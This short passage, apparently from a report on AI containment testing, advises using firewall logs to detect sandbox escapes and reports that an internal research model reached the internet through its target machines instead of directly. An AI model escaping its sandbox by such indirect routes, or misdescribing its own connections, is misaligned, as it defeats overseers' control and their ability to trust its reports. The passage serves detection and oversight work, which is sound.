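Network logs would have been a better place to start for this question. A sandbox that is supposed to be closed should make no successful connections to the internet, so even one in a firewall's log is a finding, whatever the agent wrote about it. The investigator can then match the connection to a run by time, as the ROME team did. But the log has to cover every route out of the test, including those through the target machines, because the internal research model reached the internet through its targets rather than directly from its own machine.
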